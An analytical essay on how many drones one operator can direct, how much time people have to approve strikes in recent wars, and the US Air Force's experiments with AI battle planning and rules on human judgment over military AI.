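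Sharing one pilot among several drones still saves a lot of pilot time. Five pilots who each flew one bomber out and back would spend about 52 minutes each, or 260 minutes in total. With two-minute gaps, one pilot can complete the raid in an hour and has nothing to steer for most of it. The reduction in people is smaller. Five drones with full crews of six would need 30 people, and sharing a pilot would reduce that to 26.

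In theory, the pilot could handle far more than five bombers. If each one flies for 50 minutes and needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 50 ÷ 2 + 1 = 26. Lasar's Group stops at five, so something else probably sets the limit. The unit may not have enough launch crews, aircraft or worthwhile targets, or its planners may be leaving a margin for bombers that run into trouble on the way.

One pilot also cannot attack with all five drones at once. Euromaidan Press notes that a massed raid under manual control needs a pilot for every drone. With one pilot, the strikes are spread over ten minutes, so the first explosion warns everyone else. That matters little if the target is a bunker, but a column of trucks could scatter before the second bomber arrives.

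### Letting the drones divide up an attack

Software from the company Swarmer also coordinates the final attack, so the drones do not have to wait their turn for the pilot. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report on its use in combat. A typical mission uses three drones, and one Ukrainian unit had flown more than 100 such missions. Other units had launched up to eight drones together, and the company had tested the software with 25.

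*Drone Swarms Go to War* describes a swarm in which one drone scouts and two carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator sets the search area, picks targets from the scout's video and orders the attack. The software then works out when each bomber should act, based on its distance to the target, its bombs and its remaining battery power. The bombers keep attacking until the software recognises that the target is destroyed.

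The operator therefore chooses the target ("in the loop") but can only veto the bombs that follow ("on the loop"). To make enemy interference harder, the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute. If a civilian walks into view just after a transmission, an order to abort has to wait almost 60 seconds. Lasar's pilot, who is connected during the strike, can hold the bombs back without that delay.

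The phrase "one operator for three drones" also leaves out two crew members, because Swarmer's system needs a planner and a navigator as well as an operator. The same mission would otherwise take nine people, so the system cuts the crew by two-thirds but still uses one person for each drone. The ratio improves only when the same three people launch more drones, such as eight.

Reports differ on how common this has become. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms a battlefield staple in Ukraine, while RUSI wrote in July 2026 that nobody had used them there on any meaningful scale. The 100 missions support RUSI's view. According to Straight Arrow News, the unit flew them over about a year, or roughly two a week, in a war where drones cause most of the casualties.

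Communication between drones is one obstacle to larger groups. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. A group of 100 drones contains 4,950 pairs, so a network in which every drone reports to every other soon runs out of capacity. In March 2026, some Ukrainian analysts said that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, largely because of this problem, according to *Stronger together*.

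Swarm drones would also cost more. Andrii Chulyk, head of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimated that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night drone that can lock on to a target. A commander could buy three or four piloted drones for the same money, but would have to find pilots for them.

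Sine Engineering's own system, Pasika, leaves more of the work to the operator. The drones fly to an area and circle there. According to MEXC, the operator switches between their cameras, identifies targets and tells a drone to strike. Because the drones can circle, they don't have to arrive at exact intervals, but they use battery power while they wait. Ukrainian troops use Pasika in combat. Sine Engineering, which sells the system, claims that it makes operations three to five times as efficient.

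Chulyk says 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. With his company's software, a small quadcopter flies to an observation point by itself, stays for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. One person can keep several in the air this way but cannot watch several videos carefully at once, so the area under observation may grow faster than the number of things anyone notices.

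### Many drones launched together

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for drones that coordinate with one another. People often use it for any large drone attack, including Russia's raids with hundreds of Shaheds, the long-range one-way attack drones of Iranian design. A hundred drones that take off together and follow preset routes are a salvo. They become something closer to a swarm if they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group.

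The difference between a salvo and a swarm matters once the defenders start shooting. Suppose 100 drones set out for 100 targets and 20 are shot down on the way. In a salvo, the 20 targets assigned to those drones escape, and they could include the most important ones. In a swarm, the 80 surviving drones can switch to the 80 targets that matter most.

By this standard the Shahed raids are salvos rather than swarms. Militarnyi found no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets or reorganise an attack in flight, although some decoys may relay communications. Spiderweb was not a swarm either, although it used 117 drones and software that could finish an attack. It succeeded because people had planned it for 18 months. Lasar's bombers and the ministry's cargo drones also follow routes that a planner worked out for the whole group. RUSI prefers the clumsy but accurate name "single operator,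 multi-platform" for most current systems.

*Stronger together* describes an intermediate case, the Russian V2U attack drone, whose wing colour indicates its place in the order of attack. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over that target. This requires no radio and so cannot be jammed, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and draw the others after it.

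The number of drones per person can be almost meaningless when drones are launched in a salvo. One person can press a button to launch 1,000 drones on fixed routes, and has nothing to decide after that. Claims that one Chinese soldier can direct a large swarm call for the same caution. RUSI notes that visions of Chinese drone clouds attacking Taiwan are sometimes based on light shows, which are entirely pre-programmed. China has not fought a war with such drones, so any ratio claimed for them must come from a test, an exercise or a promotion. The ratio would be meaningful only if the soldier could redirect the drones in flight, and if it included the people who planned the routes, prepared the aircraft and watched the screens.

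### Company tests of 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers' claims are also hard to compare. The maker of Russia's Artemida-10, an FPV drone, told the news agency TASS that one operator can control five at the same time from one console. www1.ru's *A swarm of five FPV drones per operator* (2026) stresses that all five fly at once and that the operator does not switch between them. But five drones can be in the air together while the operator looks at only one, as with Lasar's bombers, so the claim doesn't establish how many the operator is attending to.

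In June 2026 the American company Shield AI tested its Hivemind software in Oklahoma with two types of drone. One type circled high up and relayed messages to fast attack drones below. According to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), the software changed routes and reassigned targets in flight without human help, and the developers predicted a permanent end to the ratio of one operator per drone. The test is relevant to coordination under jamming, but it doesn't establish how many drones a soldier could supervise, because that depends on which decisions the soldier still makes.

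The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics also announced that one operator had controlled several of its aircraft (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*). The table lists these announcements alongside two of the systems that Ukrainian troops have used in combat.

| System | Drones per operator | What the operator does | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group | Up to 5, guided one at a time | Lines up each strike by hand | A combat unit's practice |
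| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8 | Sets the area, orders the attack, can abort | Combat, with a crew of three |
| Artemida-10 | 5 in flight together | Controls them from one console | The maker, before combat trials |
| Auterion's Nemyx | Several | Selects a target | A US government video and the maker's demonstrations |
| Shield AI's Hivemind | No ratio given | Supplies the mission plan and updates | The maker's test |
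| Aeronautics | Several | Controls them from one station | The maker's demonstration |

At a 2026 demonstration by Applied Intuition in Britain, a speaker told Janes that having one operator supervise several systems was still an "ambition". More automation can also require more people. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade told Euromaidan Press that automatic launch from ground robots creates technical problems that somebody has to solve.

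### Fighter pilots with unmanned wingmen

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned jets that accompany crewed fighters. In June 2026 it chose two designs for production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 aircraft.

Military Machine, an enthusiasts' site, gives the planned ratio as two or more collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) for each F-35A and F-47 fighter, and Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes "several uncrewed teammates" per crewed aircraft. These are plans for buying and organising a fleet. A thousand CCAs would provide two for each of 500 fighters, but that calculation doesn't take into account how many a pilot can manage.

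The flight tests have been more modest. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a CCA, a single FQ-44 prototype, from the cockpit for the first time (D'Urso 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave it "high-level directives" (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*), and the aircraft flew itself. F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCAs in service, according to Trevithick (2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

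A separate trial at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida directly examined pilots' workload and situation awareness. The main aim was to learn how a pilot copes with flying a fighter while managing several autonomous aircraft. An F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s, unmanned jets that stood in for CCAs, in a simulated fight against two opponents beyond visual range. Because only two XQ-58s flew, no pilot can have directed more than two. Aerospace America reports that the test team recommended changes.

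Other tests concerned the aircraft rather than the person directing them, so they do not show how well one pilot performs with two or more aircraft. In July an FQ-44 prototype fired a missile at a digital target. In November *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCAs had flown in formation for the first time and practised long-range air combat using Shield AI's software. By December four were taking part in their largest evaluation so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

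A ratio of two aircraft per pilot also leaves out the people at ground stations and the crews who prepare and launch the aircraft. Air Force Materiel Command announced that in August the Air Force evaluated portable ground stations for controlling CCAs from temporary bases.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force procurement, warned on 1 December 2026 that operators already faced a "massive cognitive load". *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he first made the point about military operators in general, then applied it to CCAs. He compared the solution to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He said software would combine the data from many sensors, and the person would still be responsible for deciding what to shoot. Cropsey was judging work still to be done and gave no measurements from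 pilots with CCAs, but he spoke from inside the programme and had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

The American fighter pilot's job is harder than that of Lasar's pilot in two ways. The American has a fighter to handle and may be under attack, while the Ukrainian sits on the ground with nothing else to fly. The Ukrainian unit can also space out the moments when its bombers need help, because it chooses when to launch them, whereas the American can't control when enemy fighters arrive. If two CCAs meet the enemy together, both may need a decision from the pilot just when the pilot's own aircraft is in danger, much as two busy Predators would both have needed their pilot at once.

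The Air Force could give the software more authority for those moments, or pass control of a CCA to someone on the ground. Ground control would again depend on the data link, which an enemy would have good reason to jam during the fight.

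## How long people have to decide in present wars, 2023 to 2026

People in recent wars have had from a few seconds to several weeks to make a decision, depending on whether they were stopping a missile, approving a target or planning an operation. A ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile, but when a headquarters sets the time limit, such as 20 seconds per target, it can often give its officers longer.

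### Stopping a missile in the Red Sea

In late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the US Fifth Fleet, told CBS that a missile took about 75 seconds to reach its target. A destroyer captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" of that to decide whether to shoot it down, according to the Palestine Chronicle's quotation from the interview. Task & Purpose also reports that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

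Cooper did not explain what happened to the other 60 seconds or so, but an example with invented distances shows how a number like his can arise. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 55 miles away, flying a mile every second, and the crew want to destroy it at least 20 miles from the ship. Their interceptor flies at the same speed, so it needs 20 seconds to get there and must launch while the missile is still 40 miles away. The missile reaches that point 15 seconds after detection. If the crew spend six of those seconds confirming that the missile is real and heading for a ship, the captain has nine seconds left to decide whether to fire.

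A longer-range radar would give the captain more time, as it does against aircraft. A faster interceptor would also help, because one that flew twice as fast could launch ten seconds later, though faster enemy missiles could eliminate that gain.

Cruise missiles are slower than the ballistic missiles the Houthis also used, but they can get very close before anyone stops them. Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a CNN story, reports that one came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. US destroyers had shot down earlier missiles at least eight miles away. At 600 miles an hour, a plausible speed for such a missile, it would cover eight miles in 48 seconds and one mile in six seconds. The Gravely stopped it with an automated close-range gun, and the crew's most useful decision was probably the earlier one to have that gun ready.

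Most drones must give crews longer than the 9 to 15 seconds that The Palestine Chronicle also applies to them. A propeller drone at 120 miles an hour takes half an hour to fly 60 miles. Task & Purpose describes an attack in which the Houthis fired twelve one-way drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours. A crew facing such an attack may have plenty of time for each drone and still be exhausted when a missile arrives.

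Crews also made some decisions long before a launch. Cooper, who by January 2025 was deputy head of US Central Command, described how sailors on the USS Stockdale had prepared for attacks. On at least three occasions, they used data from a regional headquarters to adjust their radar and tactics in the six to nine hours before the ship went into danger (Defense One, 2025). Cooper counted 170 Houthi attacks on US warships in 15 months, which gave the Navy many chances to learn between attacks. Those lessons could help later captains make better use of the few seconds they had to decide.

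The enemy set the final deadline in these cases, although the Navy accepted it in advance by sending ships within range. A captain who waits too long may lose the ship, while firing by mistake usually just wastes an interceptor. But the target may have people aboard, as did the airliner shot down by the Vincennes and the aircraft hit by Patriot batteries.

### Approving targets in Gaza

The best-known claim about rapid approval of targets comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person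 was a man, even though they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, which is credible because several officers gave similar accounts, but it is not a measured average for the whole army. Settling the matter would require the military's records of when each file was opened and approved.

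If the testimony is accurate, a 20-second check could reveal that the program had mistaken a woman for a male militant, but not that it had mistaken a male teacher with a militant's old phone for one, because the officer was checking whether the target was male.

It is not clear that the enemy imposed this deadline. According to Abraham, the army often attacked suspects at home at night, and evidence that a man is a militant does not go out of date in 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, it would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. That is slow for an army that wants to strike thousands of people in the first weeks of a war, but an army can hire more analysts or strike fewer people.

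Some decisions do have a deadline. A rocket crew may fire and drive away within minutes, and a suspect may leave the house where he was seen. An officer can sometimes examine the evidence about a suspect in advance and leave only the location and bystanders to check at the last moment. Those last checks may still be hard, because a family can enter a building after the officer has looked.

### A thousand decisions an hour

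The US armed forces wanted to attack many targets quickly long before today's AI systems existed. *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted in 1995 that American aircraft might engage 1,500 targets in the first hour of a war. One person approving those targets in turn during that hour would have 2.4 seconds for each.

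Planners would not have to work that way, because many targets at the start of a war are buildings, runways and radars that do not move and can be reviewed before the attack. In one 40-hour week, 75 people could spend two hours on each of the 1,500 targets without slowing the attack. A high rate of strikes is therefore weak evidence of hasty approval unless it is also clear when the reviews took place.

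This changes once the prepared list runs out. Dougherty expects precise weapons to make battles much shorter, because a force that can be seen can be hit, sometimes within minutes. In such a war, the attacker sets the pace and the defender has to respond to it. Dougherty also cites a 2019 estimate by the US director of national intelligence that American agencies would need more than eight million imagery analysts if existing trends continued. He concludes that AI will have to help find and sort targets.

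*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If the work were split among 20 people, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and with 100 people each would have six minutes. The corps hoped to use about 20 people, far fewer than such a task had needed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps itself chose the hourly goal and the staff size, which together would make the time per decision short.

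There is less evidence from US operations. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to find targets for American strikes in the Middle East that month. She said that people constantly checked its recommendations, which would mean that the software did not choose targets alone. Her statement does not show how long a check took or how often someone rejected a recommendation.

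An article in War on the Rocks argues more generally that haste in AI-assisted targeting comes from institutions. Doctrine, commanders' attitudes and the way an armed force evaluates its officers determine whether those officers treat judgment as a duty or an obstacle. If a headquarters rewards the number of targets processed, software will help it process more. The article also distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which the commander can at least see the other targets, from cases where software narrows the choice earlier and the commander may never learn that there was an alternative.

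The argument is persuasive for deliberate strikes, but it does not apply to every urgent decision. An officer defending troops under fire has little time because of the attack, regardless of what headquarters rewards.

### Plans in seconds at Las Vegas

Planning usually allows more time than approval. The US Air Force has tested how far AI can speed up planning in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and Air Force programmers wrote software during events of about two weeks, and military staff tried it in simulated battles. The experiments studied the work of battle managers, who decide which aircraft, weapons and sensors should deal with each problem.

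In the first round, in 2025, a staff of Americans and Canadians worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, decisions were seven times faster with AI, and there were three times as many valid solutions. Machine errors were about as common as human ones. The staff always used AI in the second scenario, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

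The second round, in July 2025, concerned a narrower task called "match effectors", choosing the best available weapon for a target. This can be difficult because a battle manager may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that one airman needed about ten minutes to do this without AI. The AI tools produced a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

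The reported speed-up in that round ranges from 16 to 400 times, depending on what was counted. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude compared ten machine plans in about eight seconds with three human plans in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the machine produced 400 times as many plans per second.

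Claude added that some of the machine's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed in unsuitable weather. A planner who did not know the weapon might miss this mistake because the plan looked complete.

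Checking can use up much of the time the software saves. If a planner needs one minute to check each of the ten machine plans, the total is just over ten minutes, against 16 for the three human plans, so the saving falls from more than 99 percent to 37 percent. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, around 300 per problem. Checking 6,000 solutions for ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, so staff would have to rely on the software's ranking and look only at the first few.

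The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that the software was as accurate as people in the second round. In one case about 70 percent of its recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to over 90 percent.

### The 97 percent and the 48 percent

In the third round, in September 2025, people from the United States, Canada and Britain planned full courses of action for problems such as an airstrike, a damaged air base or a drifting Navy ship. They typically took around 19 minutes, and judges considered 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options passed. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, adds that the team saw no "hallucinations", meaning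 made-up outputs from an AI model.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund described several advantages the machines had. To put people under stress, the organisers gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of weapon data, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

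Also, the 97 percent describes the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes people in general. Comparing the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, would probably have shown a smaller gap. The weather was also simplified. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the third round was a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude had described after the second.

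Even so, the result is good evidence that software can beat people at quickly assembling an unfamiliar plan from clean data. Staff officers in war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and forgetting a missile's range is a real weakness. The result is weaker evidence about a war in which data are missing or the enemy has falsified them. The experiment also covered only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force counts in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, doing one instantly would shorten the process by about 8 percent.

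In a May 2026 Air Force experiment, software from different companies worked together to identify what needed attention, match weapons or other resources to it, and propose courses of action.

| Round | What the staff or software had to do | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | Solve various battle-management problems | 7 times faster with AI | Errors about as common as human errors |
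| Second, July 2025 | Choose weapons for targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Accuracy similar to people's, with some subtle errors |
| Third, September 2025 | Propose full courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 percent usable from the best tool, 48 percent from people |
| Combined, May 2026 | Three functions in sequence | 5 or 6 taskings in the time of one | Analysis still under way when the Air Force described it |

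The task changed each time, so the figures in the table do not show steady progress on one test. The last figure comes from a single captain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the captain's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and now completed five or six in that time, or roughly ten minutes each. This gain is smaller than the one in the second round, but it covers more of the work and may be closer to what a real staff would experience.

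Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or usable plans in the July 2026 round. Ohlund said in the article that the future of battle management was not just about faster reactions, and that the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems in which staff had to weigh trade-offs and no answer was perfect. Such problems are harder to score because two competent judges may disagree about whether a plan is good.

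The organisers chose the time pressure in these experiments to make them realistic, but a real staff could often choose how fast to work too. If an airstrike must be ready in 19 minutes and software writes a plan in one, the staff can spend the other 18 checking it and considering alternatives, or they can launch 18 minutes earlier. Launching earlier may be right if the enemy is about to move. Otherwise the software can give people more time to think, if their commander allows it.

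### Whether officers catch the mistakes

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public respond to machine advice. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken chatbot and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

This is encouraging, because the researchers had reasons to expect officers to be especially prone to automation bias, including the pressure to decide quickly on an automated battlefield. West Point made people and machines a special academic theme in 2024–25, and the training may have helped. But cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and they may decide differently in a study than tired officers would in the third week of a war.

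Another study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a detailed replica of an AI system for military targeting. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) quotes findings, apparently from the same study, that count against automation bias. People were reluctant to follow the algorithm, particularly when an attack threatened heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). When the system explained its recommendations, they became less reluctant and evaluated the advice more thoughtfully.

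Reluctance to accept machine advice can also do harm, since an officer may reject a correct warning that civilians are present. It also casts doubt on the idea that people simply approve whatever a computer proposes. Both studies suggest that training and display design can change how people treat such advice.

The more direct evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made assessments with and without AI, sometimes under time pressure. Automation bias was not their main problem, but under time pressure they relied more on the AI, and its wrong suggestions appeared to do more damage. AI also seemed to reduce the overall drop in performance that time pressure caused. Experts in a hurry may therefore do better on average with AI but be less able to notice when it is wrong.

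The same thing could happen to an officer approving targets, though pathologists do not work under fire and the study's time pressure was artificial. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, adds that leaders may fail to act because the machine made no recommendation. An approval step cannot catch this error, because the officer has no recommendation to review.

### What the rules require

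The main US rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which replaced the one Human Rights Watch and IHRC had discussed, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

The directive requires a special review by senior officials for most new autonomous weapons, before development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, such as the gun that saved the Gravely, provided they target objects and not people. The exemption is sensible because the enemy's attack determines how long the defenders have to decide, and the target is normally a missile.

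Because the directive concerns weapons, it is much less relevant to software that only recommends targets. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour, each for a strike by a piloted aircraft, is not using an autonomous weapon, but general law still applies. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as binding on every state.

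Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they gave a group of experts until 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group's drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which again does not specify how many seconds a person should have to decide. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. The General Assembly grew impatient with this and voted 166 to 3 in December 2024, with Russia among the three against, to hold further talks in New York, where a majority can decide.

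Most recently, the United States and China appear to have reached an understanding on military AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

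A requirement that people be involved in any military decision could cover every shot by an armed drone, but if they need only be involved in launching a major operation, a president could order an invasion and leave every target in it to software.

China's published account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi was stating what he wanted, and he could have been referring to civilian AI as easily as to weapons. The agreement on military decisions is known only from Bessent's remarks to the broadcaster CNBC, and did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

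By comparison, the White House put the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons in writing (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). That agreement covers one decision, which a president can reserve for people without slowing the rest of a war. A rule for all military decisions would affect thousands of officers and be much harder to define.

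Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two countries took a more practical step in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel could help leaders stop a flash war from spreading, but it would probably be too slow to prevent the first exchange of fire.

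### Whether approval in a few seconds counts

An officer who approves an attack in five seconds is "involved" in the decision in the ordinary sense of the word. The best argument that this is enough rests on the decisions and preparation that came before. A commander may have decided where a weapon is allowed to fire and at what, analysts may have studied the target for weeks, and the crew may have trained for exactly this situation. The officer then needs the last five seconds only to check for something unexpected. Requiring five minutes would add little to the earlier judgments, and aboard a destroyer the delay could kill the crew.

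A person who has no time to examine the evidence can only confirm the machine's output. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns against treating the technology itself as the main source of risk in military AI, since AI also changes how people divide and carry out their tasks. If pressing a button counts as judgment, a rule requiring judgment forbids almost nothing, because an armed force could comply by hiring someone to press the button. It would then also have a person to blame for the machine's mistakes.

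The first argument is convincing for the captain in the Red Sea, who had prepared for hours, faced a deadline set by the enemy and was usually shooting at an object with nobody in it. It fails for the 20-second check Abraham's sources described. They said nobody else was required to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choice, so there was no earlier human judgment for the check to complete. The duty to do everything feasible separates the two cases in the same way. Fifteen seconds of checking may be all that is feasible with a missile in the air, but an army does not meet the duty if it could have given a sleeping man's file to another analyst and did not.

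Between these cases, the time needed depends on the evidence and the person reading it. An armed force could measure it by planting known mistakes in exercises and counting how many officers reject within a set time. If they catch two out of ten in 20 seconds and eight out of ten in five minutes, the 20-second check falls short of the judgment the rules require. A commander could also use the result to work out, before an operation begins, how many officers it needs.
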